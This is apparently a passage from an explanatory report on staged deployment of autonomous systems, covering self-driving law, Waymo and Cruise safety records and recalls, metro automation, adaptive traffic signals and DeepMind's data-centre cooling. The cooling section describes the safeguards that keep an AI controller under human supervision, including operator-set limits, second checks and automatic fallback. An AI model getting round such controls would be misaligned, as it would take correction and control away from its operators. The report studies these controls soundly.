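Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the handover problem partly by assigning legal responsibility. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some authorised cars have a "user-in-charge", who sits at the controls and must take over when the car signals. While the car is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead. Other cars have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

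The Act thus leaves little legal room for a car that drives itself while its owner is held responsible for not watching the road. It also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could make people think it can drive itself. The government planned to make permits available for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

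China at first allowed handovers only in narrow conditions. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars. A Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. The low limit in Chongqing fits Bainbridge's rule, because a car in a traffic jam can usually stop with little risk if its driver fails to respond.

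Robotaxis in China depend heavily on permits from individual cities. The technology company Baidu opened its Apollo Go service to the public in Changsha and Beijing in 2020, with safety staff at the wheel. In April 2022 Beijing let Baidu leave the driver's seat empty as long as an employee sat beside it, the arrangement Tesla later used in Austin. That August, Wuhan and Chongqing became the first Chinese cities to let the company charge for rides with no staff in the car.

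Under those permits, Baidu started with five cars in each city and could run them only during the day, within 13 square kilometres in Wuhan and 30 in Chongqing. By 2024 its Wuhan service covered more than 3,000 square kilometres. Baidu reported over 250,000 fully driverless rides a week across its network at the end of October 2025, about half the figure Waymo announced the following year.

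## What the driverless record shows about safety and correction

Waymo has now driven far enough without human drivers for researchers to compare its crashes with those of people driving on the same streets. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile. The crash record shows much less about deaths, and it leaves out many of the service's failures since 2025, because a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance often hits nobody. A staged approach is supposed to reveal both crashes and these other failures, and lead to their correction.

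### Waymo's crash figures

Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of who caused them, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
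|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Almost half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions at intersections. In *New Study*, an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo credited the drop in intersection crashes largely to its cars noticing when another driver runs a red light. Rear-end collisions fell much less and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. A car can avoid braking abruptly, but it can do little to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

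Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded areas have more crashes per mile and a fleet that worked mainly downtown would otherwise look worse than it was.

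The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same rate. Counting crashes for the people but crashed vehicles for the robotaxi would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

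The road safety agency NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the number of injury crashes it expects from human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 1,024 expected crashes would fall to about 696 (1,024 × 0.68), and Waymo's 183 would be 74% fewer instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

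The benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. This comparison helps a city estimate what would happen if Waymo replaced average driving, but it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, which might explain part of the gap. Over 25 million miles, a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

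Other differences are harder to remove. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people could be hurt in a crash. This probably explains little, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The comparison also excludes freeways, which is more serious because California barred Waymo from them in November.

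### How much three crashes can show

Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.011 per million miles, against about 0.21 for human drivers. Its rate is based on three crashes in 271.3 million miles, so luck could have affected it. If Waymo drove the same distance again just as safely, it might have one such crash or six.

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. For an observed count of 3, the 95% interval for the long-run average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the average were 8.77, Waymo would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, Waymo would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by the mileage gives the range for the rate:

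0.62 / 271.3 = 0.0023 and 8.77 / 271.3 = 0.032 serious crashes per million miles.

Even the upper end is only about 15% of the human rate, so if the benchmark is right, Waymo had between 85% and 99% fewer serious-injury crashes, and luck can't explain the gap. Waymo sets a crash aside as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time, but counting two more serious crashes would only lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

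The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet only as safe as average drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering that distance without one.

### Deaths

Deaths are rarer still. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Call that rate F. A fleet with exactly the same rate has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, that probability has to be as low as 5%, which requires

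n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, another vehicle then struck him, and he died. Neither Waymo appears to have caused the crash it was in, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's mistake.

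One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At the national rate, drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. So even if the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were the only fatal ones in that period, we couldn't conclude that Waymo's death rate is lower. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

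Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and it doesn't publish such a comparison. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also makes a lower death rate likely, but neither finding measures the death rate.

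Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

Test driving before release covers too few miles to measure a company's death rate, which limits what any stage gate can require. When Waymo removed the driver in November 2017, it had tested for 3.5 million miles on public roads, a distance over which average drivers would have had about 0.04 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety", and recommended other forms of testing, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as they learn more. On this reasoning,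 gradual release partly serves to collect evidence that testing can't supply, and the public shares the risk while a company collects it.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026, summarised in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing Waymo's raw reports with police records would have been unfair to Waymo, because until NHTSA changed its reporting rules in 2025, the company had to report very minor incidents that most people would never mention to the police. The researchers took the reports that several companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a deployed airbag, for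 example, but not a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene.

Only 159 crashes met that standard. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, were 68% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same cities. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. If the researchers coded the crashes correctly, the Poisson interval for 64 events puts the overall reduction at roughly 59% to 75%.

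The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, although the sample there was small. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both results can be right, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and its data end in 2024. But when crashes without injuries are included, the benefit is likely to be smaller than Waymo's headline figures suggest.

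In the study, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and ten for Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't tell whether either number was high. Companies must report crashes, but they don't have to report how far they drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Of the three, only Waymo volunteers its mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

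### Tesla's missing mileage

Tesla must also report its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. In its 2025 reports on the Austin service, it asked the agency to keep the descriptions confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a Tesla had hit something or been hit by another driver. Many of its early rides had an employee in the car who could intervene, so those miles can't count as evidence about cars without one.

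Tesla had reached about one million unsupervised miles by September 2026. Average drivers in Austin would have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. An equally safe fleet would have an 84% chance of having none, so a clean record on serious injuries would be almost no evidence that Tesla's fleet was safer than those drivers. The benchmark for crashes causing any injury is about 3.25 over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding them all. Tesla could therefore already provide some useful evidence about injury crashes in general if it published its crash descriptions and exact mileage. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether its driverless cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

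Tesla publishes collision rates for customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these rates don't show how the software would perform alone, because drivers correct its mistakes. Supervision also hasn't prevented all fatal crashes. An NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, identified at least 13 in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

### The end of Cruise

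Cruise had gone through stages too. It tested with drivers, got California's permits and carried paying passengers at night in parts of San Francisco. In August 2023 the state allowed it to offer paid rides across the city at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A Level 4 car is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong, but here the attempt made her injuries worse.

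California's DMV said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection, but hadn't mentioned what it showed. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

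Cruise changed the software within weeks but couldn't restore officials' trust. Regulators rely largely on a company's own reports to decide whether it may stay at a stage, so an incomplete report can undermine every later decision. Cruise's collapse also shows that following a series of stages doesn't make a company safe, but the permits did let California take the cars off the road quickly once it learned what had happened.

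### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for buses and then drive on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In September it installed software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and as a result a waiting car could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to clear the road.

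The feature that avoided obstruction had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour. Waymo's software had already passed the company's tests in city after city when a routine update introduced the fault across the fleet.

Waymo moved quickly at first. Its monitoring recorded the earliest known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. The company began updating the 3,067 affected cars on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo owns its cars, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install the update.

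But the Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo had updated its software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they obeyed the law. NHTSA asked the company in an email whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. When it announced the recall in December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

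Another violation followed on 19 December. By then, bus cameras in Austin had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, seven of them with children visible, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Waymo said its performance had improved significantly since the software update and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers.

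An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's claim about human drivers. But a software fix that made the car stop correctly couldn't help if a person then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo had removed the driver but still relied on someone far away, who could see less of the road, to judge an unfamiliar scene.

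In November 2026, nearly a year after the recall, NHTSA still didn't know whether the remedy was adequate and opened an inquiry. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although the schools were closed for part of that time.

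NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, which doesn't seem to involve the same fault. A child got out of a car and ran between vehicles into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). This crash belongs in the injury statistics, which leave out the school-bus violations even though a child could have died in any one of them.

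### Construction zones

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began soon after it opened freeways to public riders. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that a freeway incident on 11 April 2026 prompted the company to review how its cars handled closures. Five similar cases followed in Phoenix on 19 April, and Waymo restricted some freeway driving. Even so, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 cars on 8 June.

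Some Waymo robotaxis had driven past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The resulting recall was Waymo's second large one in about a month. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that the company had recalled 3,791 cars in May because of a problem with flooded roads.

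Waymo said its cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the school-bus case, too, a usually sensible aim, keeping out of the bus's way, had overridden a more important one. Testers can check each rule separately and still miss the situation in which two of them conflict. Driving in real traffic is a good way to find these conflicts, but there are a great many of them, and correcting one doesn't necessarily prevent the next.

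Waymo judged its driverless cars ready to return to freeways and resumed rides there in July. In November, California barred them from freeways after more trouble in a construction zone. This could have happened even if Waymo was careful, because roadworks vary so much that a fix can work at every site the engineers try and still fail at the next one.

### Blocked ambulances

Waymo (2024) announced that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found its programme for working with emergency crews consistent with industry standards. The company had developed its cars' responses to sirens and hand signals with help from officials in San Francisco and Phoenix. An audit can confirm that a company has sensible procedures, but it doesn't show how often they work on the street.

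On 1 March 2026 a Waymo froze across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. The ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* reported that a police officer eventually drove the car away. Robotaxis have also blocked fire station doors, and San Francisco firefighters complained that some had trapped emergency vehicles inside.

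The day after the Austin shooting, San Francisco held a hearing about robotaxis that had stalled during a power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said police and firefighters were becoming the cars' "default roadside assistance". Waymo said emergency workers had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it wanted them to do so as little as possible. It had also trained 1,000 emergency workers in the city. Bilal Mahmood, an elected city supervisor, objected that the training only prepared public employees to do more of Waymo's work.

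Stalled cars take up officials' time on ordinary days as well. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that calls from San Francisco's traffic centre to Waymo about such incidents have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, with no sign of getting shorter. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which crash statistics don't include either.

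Emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA that Waymo's behaviour had improved and then got worse. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* relayed their account from Wired. The school-bus case shows that such a decline is possible, since an update can damage a skill the cars already had. But Waymo's fleet was also growing, so crews would have met more confused cars even if each car had become better at handling emergencies. Telling these explanations apart would require published figures for how many emergency scenes the cars encounter and how many they obstruct. Waymo publishes miles for its crash rates but no comparable figure for emergencies.

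By July 2026, NHTSA had identified an industry-wide pattern of autonomous cars interfering with first responders, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the companies that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and gave them until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem, Axios reported in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). By then, Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers for almost six years.

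### Who finds the faults and who pays for them

These cases support part of the argument for learning by deployment. Waymo's 20,000 staged tests and years of simulation had not prevented the school-bus or construction-zone failures, and real traffic revealed both. Once engineers knew the cause, they could change thousands of cars in two weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. Serious injuries stayed rare while Waymo expanded from one city to many, as they should if careful staging works. This doesn't prove that the stages were responsible, since better sensors and software would also have helped, and Cruise failed despite following a similar sequence.

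Waymo learned more slowly when it had to decide whether a fix was good enough. The company declared its school-bus update complete, but violations continued and were caught by cameras on Austin's buses, which had been installed to catch human drivers. In a city without such cameras, the fix might have looked successful to almost everyone.

How quickly a company corrects a failure also depends on how much the failure harms the company. A serious crash damages Waymo's car, leads to an insurance claim and requires a federal report. When a stalled car holds up a fire engine, most of the lost time falls on the city and most of the risk falls on the person waiting for help. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine Fast Company that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh these burdens, but that people still have to recognise the burdens.

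Some officials now want companies to bear some of the consequences when their robotaxis obstruct emergency crews. A San Francisco supervisor has proposed fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Texas is introducing licences and will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Such rules could give companies almost as much reason to avoid blocking an ambulance as to avoid denting a car.

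The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a simpler step, keeping its robotaxis away from schools for a few hours a day while it worked on the fault. This would have returned the cars to an earlier stage in one place and cost the company some fares. But the district could not require it, and the children crossing the road had not agreed to be part of the test.

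## How autonomy entered trains, traffic lights and city systems

Trains began carrying passengers with no staff on board in the early 1980s, more than 30 years before Waymo ran a car without a driver. Cities have since let software control when some traffic lights change, a few junctions at a time, and Google has let an AI run the cooling in some of its data centres. Each of these systems does one task, and an older, simpler device usually limits what it can do.

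### Trains with nobody on board

Metro operators describe how far a train runs itself with a scale called the grades of automation.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| 1 | Brakes if the train goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Drive |
| 2 | Drives from one station to the next | Sit in the cab, work the doors, start the train and watch the track |
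| 3 | Starts, drives and stops the train | Travel on board to work the doors and handle emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the whole train, including the doors | Watch from a control room |

The middle grades of train automation are safer than the middle levels of car automation. A Level 2 car relies mainly on the person at the wheel to prevent a crash, whereas signalling keeps Grade 2 trains apart even if the driver is not paying attention. The bored supervisor whom Bainbridge described can therefore do less harm on a train. The driver is still useful for noticing a person on the track or a coat caught in a door.

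London's Victoria line has run at roughly Grade 2 since it opened in 1968. Grade 4 metro automation began in 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Kobe in Japan opened an automated line that year, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Engineers designed both lines to run without drivers, so neither had to go through the lower grades first.

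They could do this with the computers of the time because a metro, like the airport shuttles described earlier, has its track to itself. Its controller mainly needs to know where the train is, where the one in front is, how fast the track allows it to go and how well the brakes work. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a,

where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, a train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 139 metres. The controller has to keep it at least that far, plus a margin, behind the last known position of the next train. Older signalling does this by dividing the track into fixed blocks and letting one train into each. Newer systems move the protected zone along with the train, which lets trains run closer together, as Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris* explains.

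Engineers can write these rules by hand and check them thoroughly. If something goes wrong, a train can usually stop where it is without much danger, whereas a car that stops in a junction may cause another problem. Many automated lines also have doors along the platform edge to keep people off the track.

### Paris converts two old lines

Paris opened line 14, a driverless metro line, in 1998. Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* reports that building a new automatic line was no particular challenge by then, but that no network had begun converting an existing line without interrupting traffic.

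The operator, RATP, chose line 1, the oldest and busiest on the network. Crews worked at night, and service sometimes ended at 10:30 p.m. to give them time. RATP's *Metro line 1* dates the first trial of an automated train to 8 July 2011. Eight automated trains then entered service alongside trains with drivers, and RATP added more until the whole fleet was automated. RATP gives 16 February 2013 as the completion date, but Intelligent Transport's *Modernisation and automation of Paris Metro Line 4* gives December 2012. RATP calls line 1 the first in the world to be automated without disruption, although Nuremberg had finished converting its U2 line in early 2010, also after a period when automated trains and trains with drivers shared the line.

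RATP removed drivers from line 1 one train at a time instead of removing part of every driver's job, so during the changeover a passenger might board a train with a driver or one without. An unstaffed train did not rely on somebody in the cab to take over at short notice, an arrangement that had worried Google in its own trial.

Line 4 took longer to automate. RATP chose Siemens for the job in 2015, and work began the next year. After test runs without passengers, automated trains joined the service in 2022, and RailTech's *Paris metro line 4 fully embraces automation* (2024) dates completion to 17 December 2023. The project cost about €480 million, or roughly €34 million per kilometre for the 14-kilometre line. The line carries 700,000 passengers a day, according to Railway Gazette. The new equipment lets RATP shorten the interval between trains from 105 seconds to 85, according to Siemens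 Mobility, which supplied it. That would raise the maximum from about 34 trains an hour to 42.

UITP counted 60 cities with at least one Grade 4 line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro track. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that put the 2023 total at 1,686 km. The two counts may include different kinds of line. Riyadh added six more lines in 2025.

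On either figure, trains on about nine tenths of metro track still carried staff more than 40 years after the method was shown to work. This is a strong example of the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Metro trains and signals last for decades, and a city that replaces them early has to pay for years of night work.

### Traffic lights that set their own timing

Anyone can enter a junction, but automating a traffic light is still easier than automating a car because the light only controls who goes next. Poor timing mostly causes delays, as long as something else prevents conflicting green lights. Many signals follow a timetable engineers worked out in advance, while adaptive signals change their timing to suit the traffic their sensors detect.

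Surtrac, a traffic-light system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, puts a small computer at each junction. The computer groups approaching vehicles into queues and platoons and treats each group as a job waiting for the same machine (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). It looks for the order that causes the least total delay, carries out the first part of the plan, and recalculates as often as once a second. It also sends the next junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect, so they can plan for cars that their own cameras can't detect yet.

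Suppose the main road has a green light, three cars are waiting in a side street and ten more will arrive on the main road in 10 seconds. The side street needs 7 seconds of green, the ten cars need 20, and each change of lights takes 5. If the side street goes first, its three cars wait 5 seconds each. The main road turns green again after 17 seconds, so its ten cars wait 7 seconds each, and the total is 85 car-seconds. If the main road goes first, its cars don't wait, but the three in the side street wait 35 seconds each, a total of 105, so the side street should go first. If the ten cars were only 5 seconds away, the totals would be 135 and 90, and the main road should keep its green, but a fixed timetable can't adjust to that difference in arrival time.

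In 2012 the researchers installed Surtrac at nine junctions in East Liberty, a district of Pittsburgh. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area in March, under the old signals, and again in June, under Surtrac, recording their position by GPS. In both months they drove each route three times in each of four periods of the day.

| Period | Reduction in travel time | Reduction in waiting time |
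|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% |

Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic can't explain the improvement. But Surtrac's developers ran the test themselves, made only a few drives for each period, and did not compare the area with similar streets that had kept their old signals. Outside the midday period, only eight of the 12 routes improved. The old system was also easy to improve on in places, because the central junction had used a single timing plan and did not coordinate with its neighbours. The reported 21% fall in emissions came from a fuel model, and the test did not measure how long pedestrians waited. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014), a later evaluation, found similar results at nine more junctions,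 and the network later grew to about 50 junctions.

Surtrac had only partial control of the lights. The ordinary signal controller still enforced minimum and maximum green times and the safe change from one direction to another. In the pilot, Surtrac could vary the length of each green but not the order of the greens. If its sensors or network failed for long, it could fall back on default timings, and engineers could easily restore the original settings. The city could therefore try an unfamiliar program without relying on it to prevent collisions.

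Google's Green Light is more cautious. It uses driving data from Google Maps, rather than new cameras, to estimate how traffic moves through a junction. It then suggests timing changes, such as starting one green a few seconds later so that cars from the previous junction don't have to stop. City engineers decide whether to make each change, so a bad suggestion has no effect unless an engineer accepts it. In October 2023 Google said the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities and could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. These were Google's own early estimates, and because they are maximums, they give little indication of the effect at a typical junction.

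Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, launched City Brain with the city of Hangzhou in 2016. The system combines traffic camera footage with other city data to adjust signals, report accidents and clear a path for ambulances. Alibaba claimed that traffic in one district moved about 15% faster, that emergency vehicles arrived in half the time, and that Hangzhou dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities.

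City Brain may well have helped, but these figures don't isolate its effect. Hangzhou was also building metro lines and restricting car use during those years, and a city can fall in a congestion ranking because traffic elsewhere gets worse. Alibaba also owns AutoNavi, the mapping company behind a widely used Chinese congestion ranking. Independent scholars have mostly studied how the city and the company share data and power. They have offered little that resembles even Pittsburgh's small before-and-after test at nine junctions in East Liberty, so the evidence for City Brain is weaker, although it is far more famous.

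### From advice to control

The clearest case of a machine moving from advice to control is the cooling of Google's data centres. The computers in a data centre give off heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that cool them affect one another in ways that are hard for an operator to predict. DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records to predict how different settings would affect energy use. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the first results. At this stage the system recommended settings and the managers chose whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

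Packt Hub reported that following the AI's recommendations took too much of the operators' effort and supervision. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision. It took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for anyone with another job to think carefully about each recommendation.

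Google did not simply connect the old adviser to the pumps. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms in the new system. The main constraints on it were these:

- It considered only actions that met a list of limits set by the operators.
- The data centre's own control system checked each instruction again, as ITWeb reported, before carrying it out.
- It estimated how sure it was about each action and discarded those it was unsure of.
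- Google kept it within a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, and gave up some savings as a result.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time.
- If they did, or if the AI failed, the ordinary automatic rules took over.

The operators' job changed from approving actions to setting limits and watching for trouble, which is the kind of work Bainbridge described. The precaution in the last item addressed her concern about people having to take over suddenly, because another machine took over first.

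Direct control reduced energy use by about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, as the system collected more data, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. The adviser had saved about 40% of the energy used for cooling, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the adviser was better. The narrower limits on direct control may also have reduced its savings.

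Cooling suits this method unusually well. Temperatures change over minutes, which leaves time for a second check, and most mistakes are reversible. Google also owned the building, employed the operators and would have paid for any damage. A city that copied the two steps for ambulance dispatch would have much less time to check each decision, and a failed check would harm people other than those running the system.

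### Building the city around the machines

A developer can build a new city to suit machines instead of adding them to an old one. Lille's engineers did this on a small scale when they gave their trains their own track. A whole district built this way might put delivery robots in tunnels and driverless cars on separate streets, keeping both away from the confusion of ordinary roads. Three well-known projects tried versions of this idea.

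In October 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. Its proposals included delivery tunnels, adaptive traffic signals and sensors throughout the public space. Residents and privacy experts asked who would own the data, and the company alarmed the public agency in charge by proposing to extend its plans to a much larger area. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Other developers have since taken over the site to build a more conventional neighbourhood.

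The Line, in Saudi Arabia's Neom development, was a far bigger project. The January 2021 plan called for a city 170 km long with no cars or streets, where AI would help run services for a population that Neom later put at nine million. Saudi Arabia sharply reduced its early targets for The Line, which has no residents, and by autumn 2025 the press was reporting that the country's sovereign wealth fund had suspended work during a review of the project.

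Toyota's Woven City, on the site of a former car factory near Mount Fuji, is the only one of the three with residents. Toyota announced it in 2020 and opened the first phase in September 2025. The plans separate streets for automated vehicles from streets for pedestrians and put deliveries underground. The first residents were mostly people connected with the company, and Toyota expects about 300 in the first phase and about 2,000 eventually. The city is, as Toyota calls it, a test course. Although Toyota is building the streets from scratch, it is starting with its own people in a small area, much as Google did with its Lexus cars.

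Sidewalk Toronto and The Line ran into trouble over money, scale and consent before their automation could be tested much, so they are weak evidence about whether machines can run a city. They do show how much a project must get right before such a test can begin. Pittsburgh needed only nine sets of traffic lights and some cameras, and could have turned the system off the same day.

### When separate systems fail together

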